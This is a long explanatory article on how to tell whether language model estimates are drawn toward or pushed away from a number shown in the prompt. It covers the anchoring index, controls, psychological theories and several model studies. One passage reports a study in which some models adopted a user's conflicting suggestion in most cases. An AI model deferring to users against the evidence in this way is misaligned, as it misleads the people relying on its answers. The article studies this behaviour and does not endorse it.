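# Testing whether language model estimates are drawn toward or repelled from a displayed reference value

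## What it means for an estimate to be pulled toward or pushed away from a number

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to end up too close to a number the estimator has seen. Psychologists first described it in people, and researchers have since looked for it in large language models, which people now ask for forecasts, valuations and scores, often with another number already in the prompt. An estimate can also err in the opposite direction and end up too far from the number. Sometimes the number is good evidence, and any careful forecaster would move toward it.

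On a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. A "Yes" contract pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 36 cents implies a probability of 36%, as the thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains. Suppose a language model is given this price along with some news and estimates the probability at 40%. Did the price pull the estimate toward 36%, push it away, or have no effect?

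We can't tell from the answer alone whether the model was pulled toward the price or pushed away from it. If the price is 36% and the model answers 40%, the right answer could still be higher, lower or the same. If the news and the price, properly combined, support 44%, the model moved only half as far from the price as it should have. If they support 38%, it moved twice as far as it should have, and if they support 40%, it made no mistake.

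The case is an ordinary one. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) describes a method that gives a model the market's probability on purpose and asks the model to revise it in the light of a text. The benchmark ForecastBench also shows the current market forecast to the models in its tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

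### Five quantities

The reference value, r, here 36%, is the number shown to the model. The reported estimate, f, here 40%, is the model's answer when it is shown r. The unprompted estimate, m, is the same model's answer to the same question when it is not shown r. An experimenter can get m by asking again without the price. The outcome, y, is what happens, recorded as 1 or 0 for a yes-or-no question, or as the realised value for a quantity such as a company's earnings.

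The last quantity is the best estimate, p, which correctly uses all the information available to the model, including any information in the reference. This subject is difficult mostly because nobody can observe p.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that a model's change of mind should be judged by the support it had at the time, because credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can happen to be right. The same applies to p, which can be well supported and still differ from the truth. For example, a 40% forecast can be the best available the day before the event happens.

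A model's estimate after seeing a reference value, p, can also differ from m, the estimate it would have given without seeing it. If the model would have said 50% on its own, a price of 36% from a busy market is a good reason to lower its estimate. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for assessing sycophancy in language models, uses Bayes' rule as the standard for such updates. The rule combines a prior belief with how likely the new evidence would be in each possible state of the world to give a posterior belief. Here p is the posterior and m is roughly the prior.

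### Proximity, influence, and attraction or repulsion

The weakest claim is proximity, meaning that the answer lies near the reference. Proximity can be measured from one answer (f − r is 4 percentage points in the example), but it proves very little, because two forecasters who read the same news will often make similar forecasts without seeing each other's. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt likewise warn that currency forecasters may cluster for reasons unrelated to how they respond to the consensus. Economists who study such forecasters use the terms herding and anti-herding, which Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann define as bias towards and away from the consensus forecast.

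Distance from the price also misleads when one compares forecasters. Suppose a poorly informed model's best estimates typically lie 2 points from the price, but it answers 4 points away. A better-informed model's best estimates lie 10 points from the price, but it answers 6 points away. The first model overstates its difference from the price and the second understates it, yet the first model's answers are closer to the price. *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information* (Chen and Jiang, 2005) derives this result for stock analysts, showing that an analyst's expected squared distance from the consensus depends on both how good their private information is and how much weight they give it. In about 1.37 million earnings forecasts, the paper found that more able analysts were further from the consensus and overweighted their own information less.

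Influence is a stronger claim. It means that showing the reference changed the answer, so that f differs from m. Establishing it requires comparing answers given with and without the number, or with a high number and a low one. This comparison doesn't show whether the change was warranted. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, asked three older OpenAI models 62 questions with a high or a low hint, and called the answers biased when they differed significantly in the same direction as the hints. But many of the hints were informative. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on the coming Sunday. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's reading, 68°F, and then one player's prediction from a forecasting game, 60°F in one version and 76°F in the other. GPT-4o's average answers differed by 15.33 degrees, nearly the whole 16-degree gap between the predictions.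 That is probably too much weight to give one player's prediction, but some movement was reasonable. The experiment can't show how much, because it didn't measure how accurate the predictions were.

Estimates can move closer to a respected number and become less accurate. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), models forecast company earnings from regulatory filings. Anchoring them on the analysts' consensus raised the share of forecasts that fell inside the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also raised the average error against reported earnings. We can't tell from the larger error alone whether the models stayed too close to the consensus or adjusted too far away from it.

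Attraction means that the answer f is closer to r than p is, and on the same side of r as p. Repulsion means that f is farther from r than p is, again on the same side. Both definitions compare f with p, so proximity or influence alone doesn't establish either one.

In one setting, the one where the modern study of anchoring began, showing that a number influences estimates is almost enough to show that it pulls them. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people what percentage of the member states of the United Nations were African. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100, and asked whether the true figure was higher or lower. Then they asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group given the number 10, and 45 in the group given 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.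 Their explanation was that people start from an initial value and adjust away from it, usually by too little.

A number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so the best estimate is the same whichever number comes up, and a 20-point gap between the groups must be error. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) adapts this experiment for language models. The model plays a manager who must choose how much of a budget to allocate. In the treatment prompt, it must first state whether it intends to allocate more than a generated figure, such as 87%. The control prompt omits that question.

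Most of the references that models see in practice are more like market prices than like numbers from a spun wheel. Tversky and Kahneman themselves described adjusting from a relevant value as a shortcut that usually works.

### One equation for all the cases

A simple model of the answer makes the definitions exact:

f = r + k(p − r)

The term p − r is the distance the answer ought to keep from the reference. The number k is the fraction of that distance it actually keeps. With a price of 36% and a best estimate of 44%, the possibilities look like this:

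| Value of k | Meaning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | copying the reference | 36% |
| 0.5 (any value between 0 and 1) | attraction | 40% |
| 1 | correct use | 44% |
| 1.5 (any value above 1) | repulsion | 48% |

A single answer is not enough to determine k and p, because an observer who knows f and r has one equation with two unknowns. The second group in the wheel of fortune experiment provides a second equation. If both groups had the same k and were adjusting toward the same p, their medians give a k of about 0.64 and a p of about 34%.

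The model comes from research on professional forecasters. Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices*, wrote the consensus forecast of a monthly economic figure, such as retail sales, as a weighted average of an unbiased prediction and the figure's recent past values. The weight on the unbiased prediction is k. They found that the typical forecast put too much weight on the past values, about 30%, so k was about 0.7. Chen and Jiang divided the weight analysts give their private information by the weight that would minimise their errors. This ratio is again k, and for their analysts it was above 1 on average. Professionals therefore err in both directions, and there is no strong reason to assume which way a language model will err.

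The equation leaves out every error unrelated to the reference. If a model exaggerates all its probabilities, it may turn a well-founded 30% into 20%. Next to a price of 36%, that answer will look repelled, with a k of about 2.7, though the model might have said 20% without seeing a price. Strictly, attraction and repulsion describe where an answer stands. Testing whether the reference influenced the answer requires a comparison with m or with a different reference.

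### Hard cases

Suppose a model is shown a market price of 36% and answers 36%. If the price already reflects all the model's information, then p is also 36% and the answer is perfect. Because p − r is zero, every value of k gives the same answer, so the copying doesn't show whether the model tends to be drawn toward or repelled from the price. Copying is attraction only when the model has information that the price doesn't reflect, which can happen even when the market is the better forecaster. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that on a set of questions from liquid markets, the prices beat a forecasting system built on language models, but a mixture that gave the system about a third of the weight beat both. Copying those prices would have improved the system's forecasts but lost the information that made the mixture better than the prices alone.

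A model that ignores a useful price can also meet the definition of repulsion. Suppose its estimate would be 50% without the price, the price is 36%, and the two together support 40%. If the model still answers 50%, f is 14 points from r while p is only 4 points from r, so k is 3.5 and the definitions call this repulsion, even though the price had no influence. The label is right because the answer is too far from the reference, and someone relying on it would do better to shift it toward the price.

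Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a conflicting assertion. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same suggestion came from a more credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. A test that only rewarded models for standing firm would favor Opus 5 and miss that it was also passing up corrections it should have taken.

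An answer can fall on the opposite side of the reference from the evidence. If the evidence supports 30%, the price is 36% and the model says 40%, k is about −0.7. This is neither attraction nor repulsion, because the model has moved away from the price in the wrong direction. A few such answers can badly distort an average. For example, a model with a k of 3 on half its questions and −1 on the other half averages exactly 1, the value for correct use, despite getting every question wrong.

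An estimate that moves past the reference value can still be correct, because the best estimate does not have to lie between the unprompted estimate and the reference. For example, a model might estimate 50% unprompted, then 33% after being shown a market price of 36%. The model may have lacked background information that the traders had, but had access to one piece of bad news that had not yet reached the market. The price supplies the background and the news lowers the estimate a few points more, so 33% may be exactly right.

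### Evidence when nobody knows the right probability

For a fair die, anyone can check a stated probability against the known one-in-six chance of each face. Most forecasting questions have no known distribution to check against. A central bank decides only once whether to cut its rate in March, and a company reports only one of the earnings figures it could have reported. The outcome does not reveal the correct probability for the rate cut or the correct spread for the earnings.

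One workaround is to use market prices in place of the unknown probabilities, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* does where it avoids using the actual resolutions. That may be reasonable for training a forecaster, but it doesn't work when the price is also the reference, because replacing p with r makes every departure from the price an error by definition.

A single outcome does not help much either, because if the event happens, 36%, 40%, 44% and even 99% were all too low. Outcomes are informative only over many questions. For example, it takes about 600 independent questions to distinguish a true frequency of 44% from a stated 40% by two standard errors.

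An analyst can still test for either effect without knowing p for any particular question, using three sources of evidence. The first is random assignment. If the reference is chosen at random, it carries no information, so any systematic gap between answers after high and low numbers must come from the number itself. The anchoring index puts this gap on a common scale. The second is realised outcomes. Each question has only one, but across many questions the analyst can check whether estimates fall too near the reference or too far from it, for instance by counting how often they overshoot or undershoot, as the S-statistic does. The third is the model's own later revisions, which can be used without any outcome. If answers that began above the price keep rising as new evidence arrives, the early answers were probably too close to the price.

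## Randomly assigned reference values and the anchoring index

The standard experiment with randomly assigned reference values comes from *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995). Psychologists call such a value an anchor, which here means a reference value that the experimenter chose.

### The standard experiment

Jacowitz and Kahneman asked 156 students at Berkeley about 15 uncertain quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest. A calibration group of 53 students estimated each quantity without seeing any number first. The experimenters used the 15th and 85th percentiles of this group's answers to each question as the low and high anchors.

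The other 103 students saw one of the two anchors with each question. They said whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor, then gave their own estimate, then rated their confidence on a ten-point scale. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the experiment for language models with the same steps and percentiles and roughly the same group sizes.

The percentiles make questions with different units comparable. An anchor 1,000 units too high would be absurd for one quantity and trivial for another, but an anchor at the 85th percentile is always a fairly high guess. The experimenters could also convert each anchored estimate into a percentile of the calibration group's estimates. If the median answer after a high anchor would have ranked at the 70th percentile among unanchored students, the anchor moved the typical student up by 20 percentile points.

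With a language model, the calibration group is usually the same model asked the same question many times. If the model gives the same height for Everest every time, the 15th and 85th percentiles of its answers are identical and can't serve as separate low and high anchors. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) instead set the anchors at the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5, which works only for questions with a known answer.

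### Calculating the index

The anchoring index divides the gap between the two groups' answers by the gap between the two anchors:

index = (f_high − f_low) / (r_high − r_low)

Here f_high is the typical answer after the high anchor r_high, and f_low is the typical answer after the low anchor r_low. The typical answer is usually the median, because a few extreme answers can distort a mean.

Jacowitz and Kahneman asked students to estimate the distance from San Francisco to New York. Students first asked about an anchor of 6,000 miles gave an average estimate of 4,000, and those first asked about 1,500 miles gave an average of 2,600. The anchoring index is (4,000 − 2,600) / (6,000 − 1,500), or 0.31. The index is 0 if the choice of anchor makes no difference and 1 if the average estimates differ by as much as the anchors do. It averaged about 0.49 across the 15 questions, and *Recognition,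 Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) uses that average as the human baseline for language models.

The index can also be negative, which means the answers moved away from the anchors. For example, if the anchors are 20 and 80, and the typical answer is 52 after the low anchor and 46 after the high one, the index is (46 − 52) / (80 − 20), or −0.1.

The anchoring index doesn't show whether one anchor had a larger effect than the other. If the unanchored answer is 50, and the answers after anchors of 20 and 80 are 45 and 65, the index is 0.33. But the high anchor moved the answer half the way from 50 to 80, while the low anchor moved it only a sixth of the way from 50 to 20. Jacowitz and Kahneman found larger effects for high anchors. Detecting such a difference requires an unanchored group, which the index doesn't use.

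The index is also more precise when the anchors are farther apart. If random variation makes the gap between the two answers uncertain by 3 points, the index is uncertain by 0.05 when the anchors are 60 points apart and by 0.5 when they are 6 points apart. But very extreme anchors can lower the index. In *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, Chapman and Johnson (2000) describe an experiment in which people priced lotteries after seeing anchors of up to 28 times the lottery's expected value. The most extreme anchors still affected the prices, but less in proportion to their size. Two indexes are therefore hard to compare unless the anchors were about equally extreme.

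### Why the experiment needs no true answer

In the equation f = r + k(p − r), k is the fraction of the proper distance from the reference that an answer keeps. If the anchor carries no information, the best estimate p is the same for both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives:

f_high − f_low = (1 − k)(r_high − r_low)

So the index equals 1 − k and doesn't depend on p. For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, the index is 20/55, or 0.36, which matches the k of 0.64 calculated earlier. The index of −0.1 in the example above corresponds to a k of 1.1.

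Errors unrelated to the anchor cancel in the same way. If a model overestimates everything by 10 points, both answers rise by 10 and the gap between them stays the same.

The index measures how much the anchors move the answers, but not where the answers end up relative to the right one. Suppose the right answer is 70 and a model estimates 50 with no anchor, 62 after seeing 80, and 38 after seeing 20. The index is 0.4, so the anchors clearly pulled the answers. The anchor of 80 raised the estimate from 50 to 62, making it more accurate. But 62 is still further from 80 than the right answer is, so the strict definition classifies it as repulsion.

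The comparison is cleaner with language models than with people. A person who has seen the high anchor can't answer as if they hadn't, so psychologists need separate groups. Jhang asked a model every question under every condition, each time in a separate call with no memory of the others, so differences between participants can't explain the gap between conditions.

### When influence is bias

The derivation depends on p being the same for both groups. If the number is informative, p moves with it. Let w be the amount by which the best estimate rises when the reference rises by one unit. The index then becomes:

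index = 1 − k + kw

An estimator with k = 1 makes no error, but its index is w, the weight the reference value deserves, rather than 0. If a price deserves half the weight, the ideal index is 0.5. In that case, a forecaster with an index of 0.3 has a k of 1.4 and is repelled from the price, even though the positive index looks like ordinary anchoring. The index therefore always measures influence, but it measures bias only when w is known to be zero.

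Randomising is not enough to make w zero, because the person or model answering may not know that the number is random. A student asked whether San Francisco is more or less than 6,000 miles from New York might reasonably assume that the questioner chose a sensible figure. Chapman and Johnson therefore recommend anchors that are obviously uninformative. In one experiment they describe, people estimated the year of Attila the Hun's defeat after considering a number made from their own telephone number. In two of their own experiments, anchoring persisted among participants who said that the anchor was uninformative, so trust in the questioner can't fully explain the effect.

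Bose also ran into this problem. To stop a model from recalling the answers to textbook questions, Bose asked about invented commodities. The index was close to 1 for these and zero for real facts. As Bose says, this result is equally consistent with the model making sensible use of the anchor, which was the only information it had about an invented commodity.

Jhang's design varies how informative the number appears. It presents the same two anchors to the model once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as figures from a reliable reference source. Subtracting the anchoring index in the random condition from the index in the reliable condition shows how much the model responds to the label. The difference doesn't show whether that response makes the answers more accurate, because the "reliable" figures are also wrong by a factor of 1.5.

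### Measures adapted to language models

For quantities that can range over several orders of magnitude, Jhang uses a logarithmic index:

log index = (ln f_high − ln f_low) / (ln r_high − ln r_low)

Suppose the anchors are 100 and 10,000 and the answers are 500 and 2,000. The ordinary index is 1,500/9,900, or 0.15. The logarithmic index is log 4/log 100, or 0.30, because the answers differ by a factor of 4 and the anchors by a factor of 100. The logarithmic index is more sensible if errors are typically multiplicative, so that guessing half the true value is as bad as guessing double. Jhang's anchors are also equally far from the true value only on the logarithmic scale. For a true value of 100, they are about 67 and 150, or 33 below and 50 above. The logarithmic index is undefined for zero or negative answers.

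Other researchers use the probabilities that a model assigns to a fixed list of answers instead of its written answer. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) asked how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died and scored nine candidate ages between 64 and 79. They measured how far the expected value, which is the probability-weighted average of the candidates, shifts when an anchor is present. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measures the shift in expected value from the low anchor to the high one and records whether it went toward the anchors, against them or in neither direction. These measures can detect a small change in the probabilities even when the model's top answer stays the same, and they avoid the random variation between sampled answers.

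But the list of candidates can itself create a false shift. Owusu and Feldman's nine candidates average 73, while Gandhi died at 78. Suppose a model's expected value is 77 without an anchor, and adding an irrelevant sentence only makes its probabilities more even. The expected value then drifts down toward 73. This drift looks like attraction if the sentence contained the low anchor, 64, and like repulsion if it contained the high anchor, 79. Comparing the two anchored prompts removes the drift, provided both sentences even out the probabilities to the same degree.

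Owusu and Feldman's main measure was total variation distance. To calculate it, one takes the change in each candidate's probability, ignores the signs, adds the changes up and halves the total. The result is the share of probability that has moved from some answers to others. The measure has no direction, as an example with three candidate answers and an anchor of 50 shows:

| Prompt | P(30) | P(40) | P(50) | Expected value | Total variation distance from control |
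|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 40 | 0 |
| Anchor pulls the answer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 43 | 0.2 |
| Anchor pushes the answer away | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 37 | 0.2 |
| Anchor only adds uncertainty | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 40 | 0.2 |

The distance is 0.2 in all three anchored cases, so it can't distinguish attraction, repulsion and general instability from one another. It does detect the last case, which the expected value does not.

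Owusu and Feldman checked their measure against the expected value and found a correlation of 0.63. This supports the measure less than it seems to, because they correlated the distance with the size of the shift and ignored its sign, so a model whose estimates moved away from the anchors could have passed the same check. Their separate test of direction is more useful. Overall, 82.5% of the shifts went toward the anchor, but for low anchors in one instruction-tuned model, the figure was 50%, no better than chance. Owusu and Feldman accept that in such cases the distance may reflect instability rather than anchoring.

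### Ways of presenting the anchor

Jacowitz and Kahneman's higher-or-lower question ensures that the anchor gets attention. It also adds a second task, whose answer can constrain the estimate. A model that has just written that Gandhi died before the age of 79 is unlikely to then give 80 as its estimate.

Putting the number in an incidental sentence avoids this. Owusu and Feldman put "The slot machine stopped on 64" before the question, which gives the model a number with no apparent bearing on Gandhi and no instruction to use it. But a null result is harder to interpret, since the model may have ignored the sentence, as people often seem to do. Chapman and Johnson describe an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which five pages of calculations with large numbers raised people's later estimates of cancer incidence, but one page did not.

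The third option is to embed the reference value in the background material, as Lou and Sun did with their temperature predictions. This is closest to how models receive numbers in practice, and the value is also most likely to be informative there.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment on language models, varying the delivery of the anchor, its distance, the model family, the system prompt, the question and the treatment of outliers. The anchoring indexes ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher who tried several versions and reported only one could have found human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to commit to a design in advance.

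### What each control removes

The simplest control is the question alone, with no reference value. The difference between its estimates and those from an anchored prompt combines the effect of the number with any effect of a longer prompt, an odd opening sentence or an additional task.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used a more closely matched control. For each anchored prompt, they kept the slot-machine sentence and replaced the number with a string of X's that took up the same number of tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text). Comparing the two prompts removes the effects of the sentence and its length, leaving the effect of showing a number instead of X's. Some of that effect could still come from seeing any number at all.

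Comparing a high anchor with a low one removes the effect of merely showing a number, because both prompts contain one. The comparison can't show whether only one of the anchors shifted the estimates, so a thorough experiment needs both anchors and a matched control.

Two more controls address problems specific to language models. A model choosing from lettered options may favour a particular letter or position, so Owusu and colleagues averaged their behavioural results over 20 random orderings of the options for each question. A model may also reproduce the published result of a famous experiment from its training data. Bose tested whether the effect depends on the experiment's name by comparing prompts that included it with prompts that presented the same task as routine estimation. Because a model could still recognise the experiment without its name, Bose also used the invented commodities,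 although this made the anchor informative.

### What the psychological accounts predict

Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens, and their explanations imply different results for these designs. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes the insufficient adjustment account, in which people start at the anchor and adjust until they reach a value that seems plausible. Someone who finds any distance from 2,500 to 3,500 miles plausible will stop at 3,500 when coming down from 6,000 and at 2,500 when coming up from 1,500. The index should therefore be larger when the plausible range is wider or when people have less time to adjust.

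The account also predicts that the higher-or-lower question is free of bias, since answering it requires no adjustment. Jacowitz and Kahneman could test this because they had set the low anchor so that about 15% of the calibration group's estimates fell below it. If the account were right, about 15% of the anchored group should have said that the true value was lower. Chapman and Johnson report that a much larger share did, so the anchor had already had an effect before anyone gave an estimate.

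The prediction that less time draws estimates closer to the anchor has also done badly in tests. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues could not confirm it in four studies with 898 participants, published in December 2025 as *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. They conclude that psychologists should discard the current version of the model, though they still expect some form of adjustment to explain anchoring.

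A second explanation is that the comparison question makes people think of reasons why the anchor might be right, and they still have these reasons in mind when they make their estimate. The reasons they recall should depend on what the comparison was about. In an experiment that Chapman and Johnson describe, people estimated the height or width of the Brandenburg Gate. An anchor presented as the gate's width strongly affected estimates of its width but affected estimates of its height much less, even though all the figures were in metres. Prompting people to think of reasons against the anchor also reduced its effect, while prompting them for reasons in its favour changed nothing, presumably because they were already thinking of those.

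*Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* reports a similar but more surprising result. People who had compared New York's average annual temperature with 102°F gave higher estimates for winter but not for summer. A question about summer already brings hot days to mind, so the anchor added nothing. Selective recall predicts little effect from a slot-machine sentence, because the sentence gives no one a reason to consider whether Gandhi died at 64. The evidence for selective recall isn't secure either. Röseler and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Harris and colleagues on failures to replicate one of the account's key results.

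On the third account, scale distortion, the anchor changes what the numbers on the scale seem to mean. A weight of 1,000 pounds may seem reasonable for a giraffe, but it feels heavier to someone who has just considered a much smaller weight, so they give a lower estimate. The effect should then depend on the scale rather than the object being judged. Other numbers on the same scale should be able to replace the anchor as the point of comparison, and the anchor should not affect an answer given in different units.

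The evidence on these two predictions is mixed. The experiment in *anchoring without scale distortion* placed twelve questions about other values on the same scale between each anchor and its estimate. The original anchor still influenced the answer, while the number people had considered just before estimating had little effect. But changing the units can remove the effect. Chapman and Johnson describe a study in which Toronto residents first considered paying either $25 or $200 to clean up lakes. Their estimates of the average resident's contribution were $14 and $36, respectively, an index of 0.13. When the question was instead what percentage of residents would pay $100, the answers were 24% and 29%, which the study did not count as anchoring. This result is hard for selective recall to explain, because reasons for thinking people would pay a lot should raise both estimates.

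## What arbitrary numbers and earlier scores do to language model answers

An arbitrary number in the prompt can have no effect on a language model's answer or replace it entirely, depending on what the model knows. Bose found both extremes when testing OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B on familiar facts and invented quantities. The median anchoring index was 0.000 for the facts and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities, with each figure based on 150 to 160 answers.

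Naming the experiment in the prompt made little difference. On familiar facts, the index was 0.000 with or without the name, whether Bose gave the model an agreeable personality, a sceptical one or none. On invented quantities, with no personality assigned, naming the study raised the index only from 0.95 to 1.01. If the model had been reproducing a textbook result, the name should have mattered more. The name did matter in Bose's version of Asch's conformity test, in which a unanimous group gives an obviously wrong answer. The same model never gave the group's answer when the prompt left the experiment unnamed, but gave it 83.3% of the time when the prompt named it.

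The model rejected the anchor in 3 to 4% of answers on invented quantities. When the anchor was implausibly small, the model sometimes gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger.

### When the anchor is the only information

As Bose recognises, a model that follows the only number it has may be using its evidence well. In the formula for an informative anchor, 1 − k + kw, w is close to 1 when the anchor is the only information, because the best estimate then rises almost one for one with the anchor. When w equals 1, the index is 1 for every value of k, because the best estimate is the anchor itself and there is no distance between them for the model to keep or lose. Bose's result on invented quantities is therefore not evidence for or against attraction.

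The rejected anchors suggest that w was slightly below 1. The model seems to have had some information about how large such quantities should be, and to have rejected anchors that were far too small. Some correction of this kind is reasonable, but an answer many orders of magnitude above the anchor may well go too far.

The zero result on familiar facts is also weak evidence that the model is resistant to bias, because a model that can answer from memory has nothing to estimate. People in anchoring experiments usually half know the answer and, as Bose notes, rely partly on the anchor. None of Bose's questions fell in this middle range, where a model has enough information to make an irrelevant number useless but not enough to answer from memory.

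### Certainty protects an answer, whether or not it is right

Owusu and Feldman covered more of that middle range with 50 questions from a collection of human anchoring studies. They tested six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For both the Llama and Qwen families, they used a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their slot-machine numbers are irrelevant to the questions, so a consistent shift toward them is an error.

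The model's certainty on a question is the highest probability it gave to any of the nine candidate answers when it saw no anchor, and its error is the distance between its expected value and the truth. The model resisted the anchor better on questions where it was more certain. A rise of one standard deviation in certainty went with a fall of about 0.04 in the share of probability that the anchor moved. Once the regression included certainty, error had no detectable effect (p = 0.48), so a model that was confidently wrong resisted the anchor about as well as one that was confidently right.

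Models are both certain and correct about familiar facts, so Bose's experiment couldn't separate the effects of certainty and correctness. Owusu and Feldman's result suggests that certainty explains the contrast Bose found.

Part of the relationship may be arithmetic, however. If an anchor always adds one unit to the log-odds of an answer, it raises a 50% answer to 73% but a 1% answer only to 2.7%. When a model has already put nearly all its probability on another answer, the shift would therefore be small, even if the anchor changed the log-odds equally on every question. Certainty would still be useful for flagging fragile answers, but its relationship with shift size wouldn't show that confident models process the anchor differently.

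Instruction tuning and distillation also appear to strengthen the link between certainty and resistance in the pooled data. The link was too weak to detect across the two base models together, but it was clear within the Llama base model and marginal within the Qwen one. Owusu and Feldman think the two models express certainty on different scales, which obscures the link when the data are combined and makes the difference between the base models and the later versions look larger than it is.

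High anchors moved more probability than low ones, especially when certainty was moderate. The main findings held when Owusu and Feldman expanded the set to 99 questions. However, a later multiple-choice experiment by Owusu and colleagues, which used a more closely matched control, makes the asymmetry less certain. The high anchor shifted the expected value more in three of the four models, but in the instruction-tuned Llama model the low anchor shifted it by 6.3% of the range of candidates and the high anchor by 2.3%. An asymmetry can also arise when there is unequal room above and below the starting estimate.

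Larger models appear in the benchmark by Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. It has 60 questions that begin with a higher-or-lower comparison and 40 that begin with an irrelevant number. They usually queried each model 100 times per condition. A comparison question counted as anchored if the high and low groups differed significantly and the index exceeded 0.4. For the irrelevant numbers, the answer had to change significantly and by more than 20% on average. These are the results for five of their eleven models:

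| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Anchored comparison questions | Anchored irrelevant-number questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

These figures measure sensitivity rather than attraction, because Huang and colleagues dropped the sign of the index. Some questions had negative indexes, and an index of −0.5 entered the average as 0.5. Dropping the sign also turns random variation around zero into a positive average. The measure for irrelevant numbers has the same problem, because it counts a change in either direction. Reasoning models did best, but they also differ from the others in size and training, so the table can't show how much the reasoning itself helped. All of these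 models are now old.

### Where in the network the number acts

Owusu and colleagues also looked for the parts of a network that are responsible for the effect. They gave 100 nine-option multiple-choice questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of one Qwen and one Llama model. For each question, they measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the correct option and the option that matched the anchor. Anchors narrowed this gap on average in all four models.

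They then treated each network as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform the information at each position. Its edges are the connections between them. The procedure was:

1. Run the anchored prompt and its matched control, which has a string of X's in place of the number.
2. Estimate how much each connection contributes to the change in the gap, and rank the connections.
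3. Keep the top-ranked connections at their values from the control run, and give everything else its value from the anchored run.
4. Measure how much of the original gap returns.

If a small set of connections restores most of the gap, those connections account for most of the effect. On a recovery score with a maximum of 1, the best method for ranking connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while the corresponding method for ranking whole components scored between 0.60 and 0.71. The effect therefore seems to depend more on particular connections than on a few "biased" components.

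Low and high anchors affected answers through mostly the same connections. About two-thirds of the top-ranked 5% were shared, and a ranking made with low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. This fits a single mechanism that carries a number from the prompt to the answer, whether the number is low or high. Rankings carried over less well between the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model. With 5% of connections kept in the base Qwen model, its own ranking recovered 92% of the low-anchor effect, while the ranking from its instruction-tuned version recovered 29%.

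Studies differ on which layers the effect arises in. Huang and colleagues swapped internal activations between prompts and located the effect in the early layers. Owusu and colleagues also found it fairly early in the Llama models, but in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models.

*Anchors in the Machine* instead measures how much each part of the prompt contributes to the answer. It divides the prompt into four fields, one of which is the anchor, and scores every candidate answer under all 16 combinations of fields. The anchor's contribution is the average change in an answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to combinations of the other fields. In six small models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, answers mostly shifted toward the anchors. The anchor's measured contribution did not always change in the same direction, so this kind of attribution can't replace a test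 of behaviour.

Owusu and colleagues also searched only for routes that made the anchor's option more competitive with the correct one, which is a form of attraction toward one exact value. They did not look for routes that push answers away. Their measure correlated poorly with the shift in expected value in one case (0.18 for high anchors in the instruction-tuned Llama model). Blocking a route that carries a slot-machine number to the answer could also make the model worse at using good evidence, because the same route may carry a market price that the model should use.

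### One experiment in 2,430 versions

All these results depend on choices that could reasonably have gone another way. Vaccaro measured how much such choices matter by running every combination of the following:

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three system prompts, one with a human-like persona, one with an incentive and one with neither
- three anchor distances
- three ways of delivering the anchor, as a comparison, embedded or incidental
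- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers, to include or exclude them

Each of the 2,430 combinations gave one anchoring index. The indexes ran from strongly negative to above 1.0, while Vaccaro puts the typical human range at 0.3 to 0.6.

Vaccaro reports the overall spread but doesn't break it down by choice, so the experiment doesn't show which choices drive it. Judging from other results, the question probably matters a great deal, since Bose's index went from 0 to about 1 when the subject changed from known facts to invented quantities. Anchor distance may also matter, because random variation distorts the index more when the anchors are close together. The number of versions overstates the number of experiments, because an analyst can apply both outlier rules to the same answers, which would leave 1,215 separate sets.

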